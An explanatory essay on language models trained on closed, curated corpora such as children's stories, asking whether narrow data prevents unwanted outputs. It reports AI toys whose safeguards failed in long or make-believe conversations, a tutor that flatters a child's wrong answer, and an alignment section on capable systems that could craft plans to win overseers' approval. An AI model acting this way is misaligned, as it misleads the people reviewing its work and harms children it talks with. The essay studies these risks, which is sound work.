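# Language models trained on closed, curated text, and whether narrow training data prevents unwanted outputs

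## What is a bounded model, and what decides what it can say?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It generates sentences by repeatedly adding one of these to the text and running again. The models behind the well-known chatbots learned from enormous collections of text, most of it scraped from the web. A bounded model is instead trained from scratch on text restricted to a chosen domain, reading level or historical period. Its builders fix that text, called the closed corpus, before training starts and add nothing afterwards.

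*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of a bounded model. The researchers filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to material from American schooling up to Grade 5 (age ten or eleven), then trained a model of standard design on what remained. When asked what gravity is, the model answered "Gravity is the force that pulls everything down", which is about what a schoolchild would write. Other researchers set the boundary by date, training only on English text from before 1931. The BabyLM project limits the amount of text instead, but as Li and colleagues point out, a small corpus can still contain advanced material, so a limit on quantity alone does not make a model bounded in the sense used here.

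People build such models hoping that they cannot repeat text they were never trained on. Whether this works depends on what stops a model from producing a given sentence.

### From a sentence to a probability

In *TinyStories*, a study of models trained on very simple children's stories, Eldan and Li (2023) test them with the unfinished sentence "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for".

A model processes the sentence as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, does the cutting. Its list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and in large commercial systems that list runs from about 50,000 entries to 200,000. The model itself is a long calculation full of adjustable numbers called parameters (LittleLearner has five billion). Given Jack's sentence, the calculation returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any number, negative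 ones included, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)) / [exp(u(1)) + exp(u(2)) + … + exp(u(V))]

Here u(i) is the score of token i, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the sum for a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Here are their four scores, attached to four invented continuations of Jack's sentence:

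| Next token | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| berries | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Mum | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00002 |
| trouble | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00000004 |

Temperature is a number the operator chooses. The program divides every score by it before applying softmax, so lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token.

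Always choosing the most probable token makes text dull and repetitive, so most systems sample instead. They draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, append it to the text, and compute a new set of scores. In the example about Jack, sampling usually produces "food", but about one time in twelve it produces "trouble".

The exponential of a number is never zero, so softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some chance at every step. Even in the last column, "trouble" has about four chances in a hundred million. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every sentence that can be built from the vocabulary has a probability above zero, whether or not it occurs in the corpus. That probability may be extremely small, but the same is true of almost any particular long sentence, including harmless ones. A small probability does not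 by itself mean that the model can't produce a sentence.

Operators can prevent a model from choosing unlikely tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) defines the two usual methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Both set the probability of every other token to exactly zero, but which tokens are excluded depends on their rank in that context, not their meaning. With k set to 2, the model can complete the sentence about hungry Jack only with "food" or "berries". If the prompt is instead "Jack was feeling naughty, so he went looking for", "trouble" may well rank first.

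### Where the scores come from

The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program takes passages from the corpus and computes, at each position, the probabilities for the next token. It then compares them with the actual next token in the book. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the correct token is "food", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82. If it is "trouble", with a probability of 0.08, the penalty is 2.53. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, then moves on to more text.

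This procedure never marks a word as forbidden. The penalty depends only on the token that did come next, so a word that never appears in the corpus loses probability only because other words gain it. The model uses the same parameters for every sentence, so an adjustment made for Jack also changes the scores for sentences that appear in no book, which is how new content can arise. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a chess model whose training games never contained a check. The model still ranked a legal block above an unsafe move of the same piece in 77 percent of comparisons.

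A pretrained model mainly continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin divide this into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses, such as "Tell me a story about a hungry boy" followed by the story of Jack. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. The textbook's example is a question about how to embezzle money, where the accepted reply is a refusal and the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. Fine-tuning is the general name for training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. All of this training changes the model's parameters, so the examples count as training data. The corpus is therefore not closed if the builder chooses the books strictly but the example conversations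 carelessly.

The prompt, by contrast, changes no parameters. Suppose a user types "A durian is a spiky fruit that smells awful" and then begins Jack's sentence. A capable model will now give "durian" a much higher probability, even if no story in its corpus mentioned one. Researchers call this in-context learning. Closing the corpus therefore restricts the training text but not what a user can add in the prompt.

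### Three ways to limit a system

Builders can limit a system by restricting the data it learns from, restricting what it can emit, or training or instructing it to decline certain requests. People often confuse these methods, largely because of chess engines. A chess engine doesn't produce insults because it can only output chess moves, but people can easily mistake its narrow training for the reason.

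*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength within a day by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in the board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. None of its outputs represents a word. According to the textbook *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. This step doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so AlphaZero would make only legal moves even with random parameters, though it would play terribly.

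A chess model limited only by its training data can still make illegal moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on the written records of 16 million human games, one character at a time, without giving it the rules. The larger of his two models made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time, so it still occasionally made an illegal one despite training only on real games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports a similar result for a model called Allie. On ordinary human games, the move Allie rated most likely was legal 100 percent of the time, after rounding, but it still gave illegal moves a combined probability of 0.2 percent. On randomly generated games, with the king in check, that probability rose to 4.1 percent. Training on game records made illegal moves rare in both models,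 but Allie gave them more probability in positions unlike those in normal human games.

Instructions can also fail to prevent every unwanted output. *ChessArena* (2025) describes a tournament in which 3.7 percent of the moves made by GPT-4.1, OpenAI's general-purpose model, were illegal, even though its prompt listed the legal moves. Maia-1100, a dedicated chess engine, made no illegal moves.

Restricting the output gives a much firmer guarantee, but it is hard to do for a storytelling program. The rules of chess fit into a short piece of code that can sort every move into legal and illegal, but nobody has such code for cruel or false sentences. A builder could let the program choose only from sentences that an editor has approved. That would restore AlphaZero's guarantee, but the program would no longer write stories.

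Makers of general assistants rely heavily on controlling how their models behave. Jurafsky and Martin quote from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's input. This one is 1,700 words long, and one line states that Claude does not provide information that could be used to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such an instruction does not remove what the model learned in pretraining, which is a large part of the appeal of leaving unwanted material out of the training data. The two methods can be used together. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) notes that developers now combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one matters less.

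### What a closed word list rules out

A small vocabulary is technically a limit on what a model can emit, although it looks like the strictest form of narrow data. Suppose a model's vocabulary is exactly 1,500 whole words that a four-year-old understands, and it has no way to write anything else. It cannot produce a slur that is not on the list because no output corresponds to that word, just as no output of AlphaZero corresponds to a swear word. The list limits the model's output even if the builder drew it up from the training books.

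The word list does not prevent cruel sentences made of simple words. A small child knows every word in "Nobody likes you, and your mother is not coming back," and "You are a fat pig" uses only words found in a farmyard story. Ten words drawn from a list of 1,500 can make about 6 × 10^31 different strings. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many for an editor to check and remove the cruel ones.

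A working model seldom has such a list. Eldan and Li built their stories around some 1,500 basic words, but their models kept the 10,000 most common tokens of a general-purpose tokenizer. Modern tokenizers store fragments as well as words so that they can represent words missing from the corpus. A tokenizer with "low" and "er" can form "lower" even if "lower" never occurred there. For stranger words, most tokenizers fall back on single letters or on bytes, the 256 values in which computers store text, so they can spell any string in any script. A model with such a tokenizer can produce the slur as well as the cruel sentence, and only the slur's low probability keeps it from appearing.

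Karvonen's chess model has a vocabulary of the 32 characters needed to write down a game. These include the space and the letters a to h, which name the files of the board, so the model could write "bad egg". Training on 16 million chess games must make that extremely unlikely, but not impossible.

### Four kinds of unwanted output

"Unwanted output" covers several different things, and there is no reason to expect narrow data to work equally well against all of them.

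One kind of unwanted output is hazardous knowledge, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. The recipe depends on particular facts and exact quantities. Those details are not in picture books, and a model trained only on picture books is unlikely to produce them by chance.

Unsuitable or offensive content depends less on particular facts. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racial slurs and personal attacks in 2016, and the company took it offline 16 hours after launch. Jurafsky and Martin recount that Tay had picked up this language from its training data, which included messages from users who seemed to be teaching it on purpose. A closed corpus would have kept those users' messages out of the training data, but it would still have contained simple words that can be used in insults.

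A model can make false statements without having been trained on a bad source. When Li and colleagues asked LittleLearner about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment from quantum mechanics, it produced "Schrödinger's cat is a cat with two faces." A comparison model, trained the same way on unfiltered pages, correctly identified the thought experiment. The narrow corpus seems to have caused the error here, since LittleLearner had the words for a fluent sentence about a cat but none of the physics.

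The last kind is bad conduct toward the user, which can consist entirely of harmless words. For example, a child might type that seven times eight is fifty-four and get the reply "Yes! You are so clever!" Jurafsky and Martin say that language models often agree with a user who is plainly wrong, and they call this an obvious problem for education. A builder could search the whole corpus and find nothing to delete, because the same reply is fine for a child who wrote fifty-six.

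## Why train a model only on children's books or another closed corpus?

Shops already sell stuffed animals and small robots with built-in chatbots for young children. Most of these toys send the child's words to a general-purpose language model built for adults, and the toy company tries to keep the replies suitable. Tests of these toys provide the most concrete argument for a closed corpus. A model trained only on children's books might produce nothing unsuitable for the company to filter out.

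### Toys with an adult model inside

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four AI toys in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports on the three that worked well enough to test fully. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, in both short exchanges and conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

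Early in a conversation, the toys mostly dodged questions about sex, drugs and violence or sent the user to a grown-up. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, was the least consistent. When a researcher asked where to find knives, the bear suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, but also advised asking an adult. With a different model selected, it gave numbered steps for striking a match. In longer conversations, its safeguards largely failed. When a researcher mentioned the word "kink", the bear listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. It also brought up sexual role-play between teachers and students, and between parents and children, without being prompted about those scenarios.

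PIRG tested seven toys the following year, and two failed in much the same way, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, both gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, R.J. Cross of PIRG estimates that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda remembers earlier conversations, so switching it off and on did not restore the safeguards, and a small child could continue a conversation that an older brother had started.

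Other testers found similar problems. Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, judged 27 percent of the replies from three toys unsuitable for children. Later in the year, its Youth AI Safety Institute tested five toys, and all of them failed. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that when testers asked outright about violence or sex, most of the five declined to answer, but a few went into detail about sex once the testers started a game of make-believe.

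The testers were adults deliberately pressing the toys, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The tests show that the toys could produce this content, but they don't measure how often children hear it at home. A safeguard on a general model has to hold for the whole conversation, including every game of make-believe, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. If the model had never learned the material, a failing safeguard would let much less through.

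The toy companies also have to build these safeguards themselves, and almost anyone can get access to the models to make an AI toy. Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG signed up for developer access to several companies' models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, while Anthropic asked about the intended use. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

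A closed corpus would solve this only if the unsuitable replies depended on material that children's books lack and the model couldn't assemble them from what the books do contain. That seems plausible for some of PIRG's findings. Miko 3, a small robot, sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO" and told the researcher about a dance move in Counter-Strike, a shooting game for players of 17 and over. A model trained only on picture books wouldn't have learned about the game. But it could probably still answer a question about where people keep knives, because picture books include kitchens. And when a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if he left, it answered that it "would feel very sad if you went away", and many bedtime stories contain similar sentences.

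The toy tests are evidence that safeguards fail, but they support narrow data only indirectly because none compared a general model with a bounded one. Safeguards can also improve. In 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Restricting output, as described earlier, is an older and firmer method, though it has the drawback already noted. Mattel's Hello Barbie (2015), for example, matched what a child said against thousands of lines that writers had prepared, and could say only those lines.

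Some researchers have started collecting the text that a children's model would need. *KidLM* (2024) presents a corpus of about 50 million words written for children and occasionally by them, and *FRENCH-YMCA* (2026) presents one in French. The people testing toys mostly want something other than a children's model. Cross, in ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*, does not count talking companions for young children among the good uses of AI, and a bounded model would not answer that objection. Legislators have taken a similar position. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* reports a five-year ban on the sale of chatbot toys in New York and a four-year moratorium in California.

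### A corpus small enough to document

A builder might also want a closed corpus to know what is in it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made this case against the web-scale collections then becoming standard. They warned of "documentation debt", where a dataset has no proper description and is too large for anyone to write one afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the builders can document.

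At 250 words a minute, one person could read the whole KidLM corpus in about 3,400 hours, or less than two years of full-time work. The same reader would need around 25,000 years to read a trillion tokens, which is roughly 750 billion words. Nobody has to read every word to document a corpus, but at the larger size people have to rely on samples and automatic classifiers, which may be wrong.

The size of a corpus also makes it harder to see whose views it contains, because developers tend to assume that a collection as large as the web represents everybody. Bender and colleagues point out that OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early model, by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. They also cite an investigation that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in that data, and 63,000 from forums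 that Reddit had banned. People who object to what GPT-2 writes can at least point to those documents, but outsiders could not do the same for its successor, GPT-3, because OpenAI had not made the training data openly available.

Filtering can also remove text worth keeping. One well-known web corpus excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This probably removed pornography and some hate speech, but Bender and colleagues argue that it also suppressed pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives. They would rather have builders choose carefully what to include than collect everything and try to remove the worst later. Librarians build children's collections in roughly this way, ordering each book for a reason.

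Documenting a model's training corpus is useful even if narrow data prevents few unwanted outputs. If the model insults a child, its builders can search the corpus for the insult, and if they don't find it, they have reason to look for another cause. This requires only that the training text influences what the model writes, which is widely accepted, and that the builders keep a record of that text.

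Closed corpora carry a risk that Bender and colleagues call "value-lock", in which a model trained on fixed text keeps repeating the attitudes of that text after society has moved on. A builder who closes the corpus has chosen this deliberately. If the books are mostly old ones whose copyright has expired, they may often show girls sewing, and the model will keep writing about girls who sew until somebody retrains it. Good documentation would let a parent anticipate this, but it wouldn't change the stories.

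### Consent and ownership

Old books appeal to developers because most newer text is under copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that developers routinely train on copyrighted text, often without paying for it, and that many rights holders have sued. Website owners also object, and the number of sites blocking AI companies' crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023.

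The Common Pile is an attempt to do without unlicensed text. It holds eight terabytes from 30 sources, all of it either in the public domain or under an open license, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. People sometimes repost another person's work under a license they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call license laundering, so the researchers left out entire sources whose labels they couldn't trust. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of a public web archive for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They also excluded text written by other language models, because it isn't settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that is free to license.

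They then trained two models of seven billion parameters each, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power but on unlicensed text. This shows that a builder can respect copyright and still get a useful model, but because the Llama models date from 2023, it doesn't show whether licensed text could support one of today's leading systems.

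Training a model only on openly licensed text does not restrict its subject matter. The Common Pile includes medical research, patents going back to 1782, millions of pages of court decisions and years of chat logs from a software community. A license governs who may copy a document, not whether it is suitable for a six-year-old, so a fully licensed corpus could still contain plenty of material about violent crime and hazardous chemistry.

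Kandpal and colleagues caution against reading too much consent into an open license. Someone who released an essay under one in 2009 agreed to every future use, but almost certainly wasn't thinking of language models. Some public-domain documents also quote books that are still in copyright.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, takes a stricter view of consent (Karen Hao, *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*, 2022). In 2018 the station invited speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read sentences aloud, and within ten days about 2,500 people had recorded some 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes the language. It acts as guardian of the recordings for the speakers and allows only uses that benefit Māori, rather than releasing them under an open license. Its leaders feared that a foreign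 company would otherwise take the recordings and sell the language back to its own speakers.

Te Hiku and the Common Pile define consent differently. The Common Pile accepts only text that anyone may use for any purpose, so Te Hiku's terms would disqualify its recordings. In both projects, though, someone with a right to the material agreed to its inclusion. Meeting that standard requires builders to trace where each item came from, including the examples used in post-training. It doesn't require the model to behave well, and the writers' permission would still be valid if a model trained on properly licensed text were rude to users.

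### Keeping people out of the data

The remaining argument comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is an argument for leaving text about human beings out of the training data for highly capable systems.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the reasoning in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), using the example of a very capable AI system that designs the public transport of a new city. The system produces a plan with supporting arguments and figures, and the planners review and approve it. Their approval counts for more if the system knows nothing about people, because the plan then probably looks good to them because it is good. A system with a detailed model of human judgment may instead have found a plan that appeals to the planners more than it serves the city. The planners can't easily tell the difference, since they have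 only their own judgment to go on.

Suppose inspectors review 100 plans, half of them sound, and approve 90 percent of the sound plans and 10 percent of the flawed ones. They approve 50 plans, 45 of which are sound, so an approved plan has a 90 percent chance of being sound. If the system then learned to make flawed plans attractive enough that 80 percent of them passed, the inspectors would approve 85 plans. Still only 45 would be sound, so the chance that an approved plan is sound would fall to 53 percent.

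Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a powerful system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. It could become extremely good at those subjects while having much less basis for deceiving its users. Such a system would roughly resemble the chess program AlphaZero, which can beat any human player even though its training data contained nothing about what people want or fear.

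Children's books would be close to the worst possible corpus for keeping a model from learning how people deceive each other. Stories are full of people's motives, and many have plots that depend on a successful lie. In "Little Red Riding Hood", the wolf finds out where the girl is going, gets there first and dresses up as someone she trusts. Hubinger's science corpus would leave out such stories but could well include the chemistry of explosives. A builder who wants to keep out both deception and dangerous technical knowledge has to exclude most of what either corpus would contain.

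For the proposal to work, a system would have to become highly capable without learning about people, and then stay ignorant of them. Its proponents were unsure of both. Kumar and Garrabrant recommended more research on systems without human models, alongside the usual approaches, but acknowledged that much of what people want from AI is hard to specify without referring to human preferences. For example, a good transport plan has to suit its passengers. Hubinger expected the restriction to rule out many valuable uses, and he thought it was an open question how well machine learning would do on scientific problems compared with other fields such as language. Besides restricting the data, he proposed using tools to inspect the system's internal workings and check that it isn't reasoning about anything beyond its scientific problems.

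That inspection matters because a system can form a model of people that nobody intended, a problem Kumar and Garrabrant raise themselves. Scientific text offers plenty of material for such a model because people wrote it for other people. For example, a warning about a common mistake in a mathematics textbook also contains information about how readers make errors.

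## Can a model learn fluent language from simple, curated text alone?

The case for a closed corpus assumes that a model can learn to write from the text left after curation. Early results with small models cast doubt on this. GPT-2 small, which has about 125 million parameters, was trained on a large collection of web text but could rarely write more than a few words before it stopped making sense. Eldan and Li created the TinyStories corpus to test two possible explanations. English might be too hard for a model of that size, or web text might be so varied that the model has to store facts about thousands of subjects while it is still learning grammar.

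### Stories written to order

Eldan and Li built TinyStories entirely from short stories that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words a three-year-old would understand. When given the same request repeatedly, these models produced very similar stories, even at a high temperature. To vary the stories, Eldan and Li put a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words into each request. If the list held 500 words of each kind, that would allow 125 million combinations. Each request also asked for random features, such as a dialogue or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and asked for a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl whose ancient house shakes in a storm until the roof falls on her decorations.

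Eldan and Li then trained models of between one million and about 80 million parameters on the stories. They wrote about 50 story openings by hand and had each model finish each opening ten times. GPT-4 graded the endings out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

| Model | Trained on | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million parameters | TinyStories | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
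| About 8 million | TinyStories | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
| About 28 million | TinyStories | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | Web text | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | Broad general data | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The TinyStories model with 8 million parameters beat a GPT-2 model more than 90 times its size on all three measures. Small models can therefore write fluent English if the training text is narrow enough. However, the comparison favors the TinyStories models, because the test used the kind of story they had trained on, while GPT-2 had trained on many kinds of web pages. GPT-4, which graded the endings, had also helped write the training stories, so it may have scored endings higher when they resembled its own writing.

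Getting facts right took larger models than getting grammar right. When a child in a story asked whether cows can fly, the 8-million-parameter model continued with "Yes, sweetheart". The 28-million-parameter model answered that question correctly, but in another story it had a mother say that people in France speak English. A somewhat larger model answered French. Both wrong answers are good English, and nothing suggests the models copied them from the corpus.

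Eldan and Li also tested whether a model could follow a combination of instructions that was absent from its training data. They made a second version of the corpus with instructions before each story. These could include words to use, a sentence to include, features such as a plot twist, or a summary of the plot. They removed every entry that had both a word list and a summary, trained a model of 33 million parameters on the rest, and then gave it both kinds of instruction together. The story had to use "come", "road" and "sad", and its plot was about a bus that envies a shiny new car, has an operation to go faster and becomes friends with the car. The model used all three words and told most of the plot, but it left out the operation. Eldan and Li illustrate the result with this one story, which shows that the model could combine the two kinds of instruction but not how reliably.

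The models did not simply copy their training stories either. In another test, the researchers cut off 100 of those stories partway through and let the models finish them. Most sequences of four or five words in the new endings appeared nowhere in the corpus.

### A cleaner set of stories

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found that TinyStories, though meant to be suitable for children, contained duplicates, garbled characters and graphic descriptions of violence. The stories were also formulaic, and 59 percent contained the phrase "once upon a time".

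Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about two million stories each in English and Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, wrote them from prompts that named a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature. The prompts also specified each story's first letter and whether its first word was a noun, adjective, adverb or preposition. The most common four-word phrase is now "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5 percent of the English stories.

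Finke and colleagues checked for unsuitable content and found that the violent stories were gone. They credit this to OpenAI having trained its newer models to behave better. A builder who uses model-generated stories to avoid depending on a general model's safeguards therefore still depends on them, because they determine what goes into the corpus. The corpus still includes troubling themes such as betrayal, which the researchers deliberately requested because they wanted models that would be useful for studying alignment.

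They trained five models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters. The best clearly outscored a 68-million-parameter TinyStories model on originality, coherence and overall quality, though the older model was nearly as good at grammar. The improvement came from the tokenizer as well as the new stories. Replacing a general-purpose tokenizer of 50,257 tokens with one of 4,096 fitted to the stories raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100. A narrow corpus allows a small vocabulary, which leaves more of a small model's parameters for everything else.

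### Is simple wording what helps?

*Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) tested whether small models do well on TinyStories because the words are simple. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.1 model write two sets of stories from nearly identical templates. The first set used TinyStories' childlike vocabulary. The second was for college-educated adults and used words from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. On a standard readability formula, the first set scored at about second-grade level and the second between ninth and tenth grade.

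The researchers trained models of up to 33 million parameters on each set. They gave every model openings from its own kind of story, and a larger Llama model scored the continuations for coherence. The models trained on adult stories did about as well as those trained on children's stories, and they learned faster. They scored above 85 out of 100 after one pass through the corpus, while the models trained on children's stories started lower and needed several passes to catch up.

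Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick think that repetition matters more than easy words. They counted the different word sequences in each corpus. Both sets of stories had far fewer than the same amount of web text, as one would expect of stories that one model wrote from one template. They then divided the coherence of each model's writing by that of its training text. The ratio was close to one for models trained on stories and much lower for models trained on web text, even though one of the web collections was about as hard to read as the adult stories.

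The evidence about repetition is weaker than the evidence about wording, because the researchers changed the wording while keeping the story format the same but never changed repetition on its own. Web pages differ from generated stories in many other ways, including subject and layout, and any of these could make them harder to learn from.

The success of TinyStories does not show that real children's books would work equally well as training data. Human authors don't all work from one template, so their books may be easy for a child to read without being especially easy for a small model to learn from.

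The story-trained models also became substantially less coherent when the opening came from a different corpus, for example when a model trained on adult stories had to continue a children's story. A child talking to a toy would be even less predictable, since children misspell words, change the subject and mention things from their day. A model that completes its builder's test stories well could still ramble when a child talks to it.

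### Learning from as many words as a child

The BabyLM Challenge, announced in December 2022, relies mainly on text and speech from people. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that entrants could use at most 100 million words. The limit included any text used to train a helper model, even in the track that allowed music, images and other extra data, so entrants could not get around it by using a model trained on more text.

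*BabyStories* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the corpus given to entrants in the main track. The corpus includes speech addressed to children, recorded conversations, subtitles, children's stories, Wikipedia articles and old books from Project Gutenberg. The paper associates this amount of text with the language ability of a child of about 13. The subtitles and Wikipedia articles cover many subjects that a parent would keep from a young child.

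Zhao and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2's design and 125 million parameters on this corpus, and it learned a good deal of grammar. They tested it on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, checking whether it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The model averaged 71 percent over 17 kinds of problem, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It handled some kinds almost perfectly but did no better than chance on others.

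They also tried to improve the models' storytelling through post-training. The models wrote stories from openings found in the corpus, and two students picked the best and worst of every four. A second model learned to predict the students' preferences, and its scores served as the reward in further training. Afterwards, a larger model with 774 million parameters wrote better stories than the smaller one, though the researchers say more experiments are needed to confirm that size helps. This method is attractive for a bounded model because people contribute only judgments, whereas post-training on example conversations would add new text to the corpus.

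Later rounds tested whether other features of childhood could make up for the shortage of words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports on 64 models. The most popular approach was curriculum learning, in which a model receives its training text in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. Three teams trained on pictures as well as text, and none of their eight models beat the organizers' baselines. In *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues added a track in which a model could learn from a teacher who adapts the material to it. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in that track outperformed the models trained on the standard text, and that the entries with pictures again failed to beat the baselines. The organizers have since merged the teacher and picture tracks into the standard ones and added a track for models that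 learn English, Dutch and Chinese together.

### A general model retrained for children

The 50-million-word corpus behind *KidLM* is much closer to what a parent might choose. It holds 286,000 documents from 21 sources, such as news sites for children, and the researchers checked each source by hand. But they built KidLM by training RoBERTa further on these documents, and RoBERTa is a general model that had already learned English from Wikipedia and a large collection of books. KidLM is therefore a fine-tuned general model, not a bounded one, and it may retain much of what RoBERTa learned about adult subjects.

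RoBERTa also works differently from a storytelling model. It learns by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides. In ordinary training, the program hides 15 percent of the words at random. For a second version, KidLM+, the researchers introduced what they call stratified masking, which hides some kinds of word more often than others:

| Kind of word | Share of the corpus | Chance of being hidden |
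|---|---|---|
| Very common words, such as "he" and "the" | 46% | 15% |
| Other easy words from a standard school list | 22% | 20% |
| All remaining words | 32% | 25% |

The last group contains many of the nouns and names that distinguish children's writing from other text. At these masking rates, it supplies about 42 percent of the masked words, compared with 32 percent under random masking. When the models completed the sentence "I am scared of", RoBERTa's first choice was "death", while both versions of KidLM chose "spiders". The change therefore came with the children's text. Stratified masking only raised the probability of "spiders" from 12 to 19 percent.

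To test for stereotypes, the researchers had each model complete the phrase "why are … so", with the name of a social group in the gap. They collected five one-word completions for each of 151 groups, including nationalities, religions and age groups. Separate programs scored the completions for sentiment and toxicity from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more positive or less toxic language. RoBERTa averaged 20 for sentiment. KidLM, which is RoBERTa with further training on the children's corpus, averaged 28, and KidLM+, which adds stratified masking, averaged 62. Mistral 7B, the best of the larger general models tested, averaged 42. For toxicity, RoBERTa scored 54, KidLM 65 and KidLM+ 67.

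The children's text seems to have removed some of the toxic completions, but most of the gain in sentiment came with the new masking method. That method also hides more words overall, about 19 percent instead of 15. The researchers lacked the computing power to try other rates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right words to hide.

Pleasant completions can be inaccurate. In another test, the researchers removed the word "bloodshed" from a sentence about observers whose presence had failed to stop it, and KidLM+ suggested "villagers", "goats" and "fun". For a sentence about captured "ringleaders", it suggested "tigers", "dogs" and "mice". The model wasn't given the missing words, so it couldn't search for synonyms, but its suggestions clearly leaned toward harmless subjects over likely ones. A child who used such a model to simplify a news article would get a gentler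 but inaccurate version.

The researchers did not test for sexual content, hate speech or violent crime, and they say they cannot guarantee that illicit content is absent. They also expect a model able to write whole passages to need far more text than they collected.

### How many children's books would it take?

LittleLearner, the model limited to elementary-school material, trained on 88 billion tokens. Suppose that a builder wanted the same amount from children's books, and that a book averages 13,000 tokens, or a little under 10,000 words. That average is an assumption, since picture books are much shorter and novels for older children much longer. The number of books would be:

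88,000,000,000 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 6,800,000

With novels of 50,000 tokens, the builder would still need almost 1.8 million of them. Picture books of 1,000 tokens would bring the number to 88 million. The same conversion gives an idea of the size of the other collections, counting three words as four tokens where only the number of words is known:

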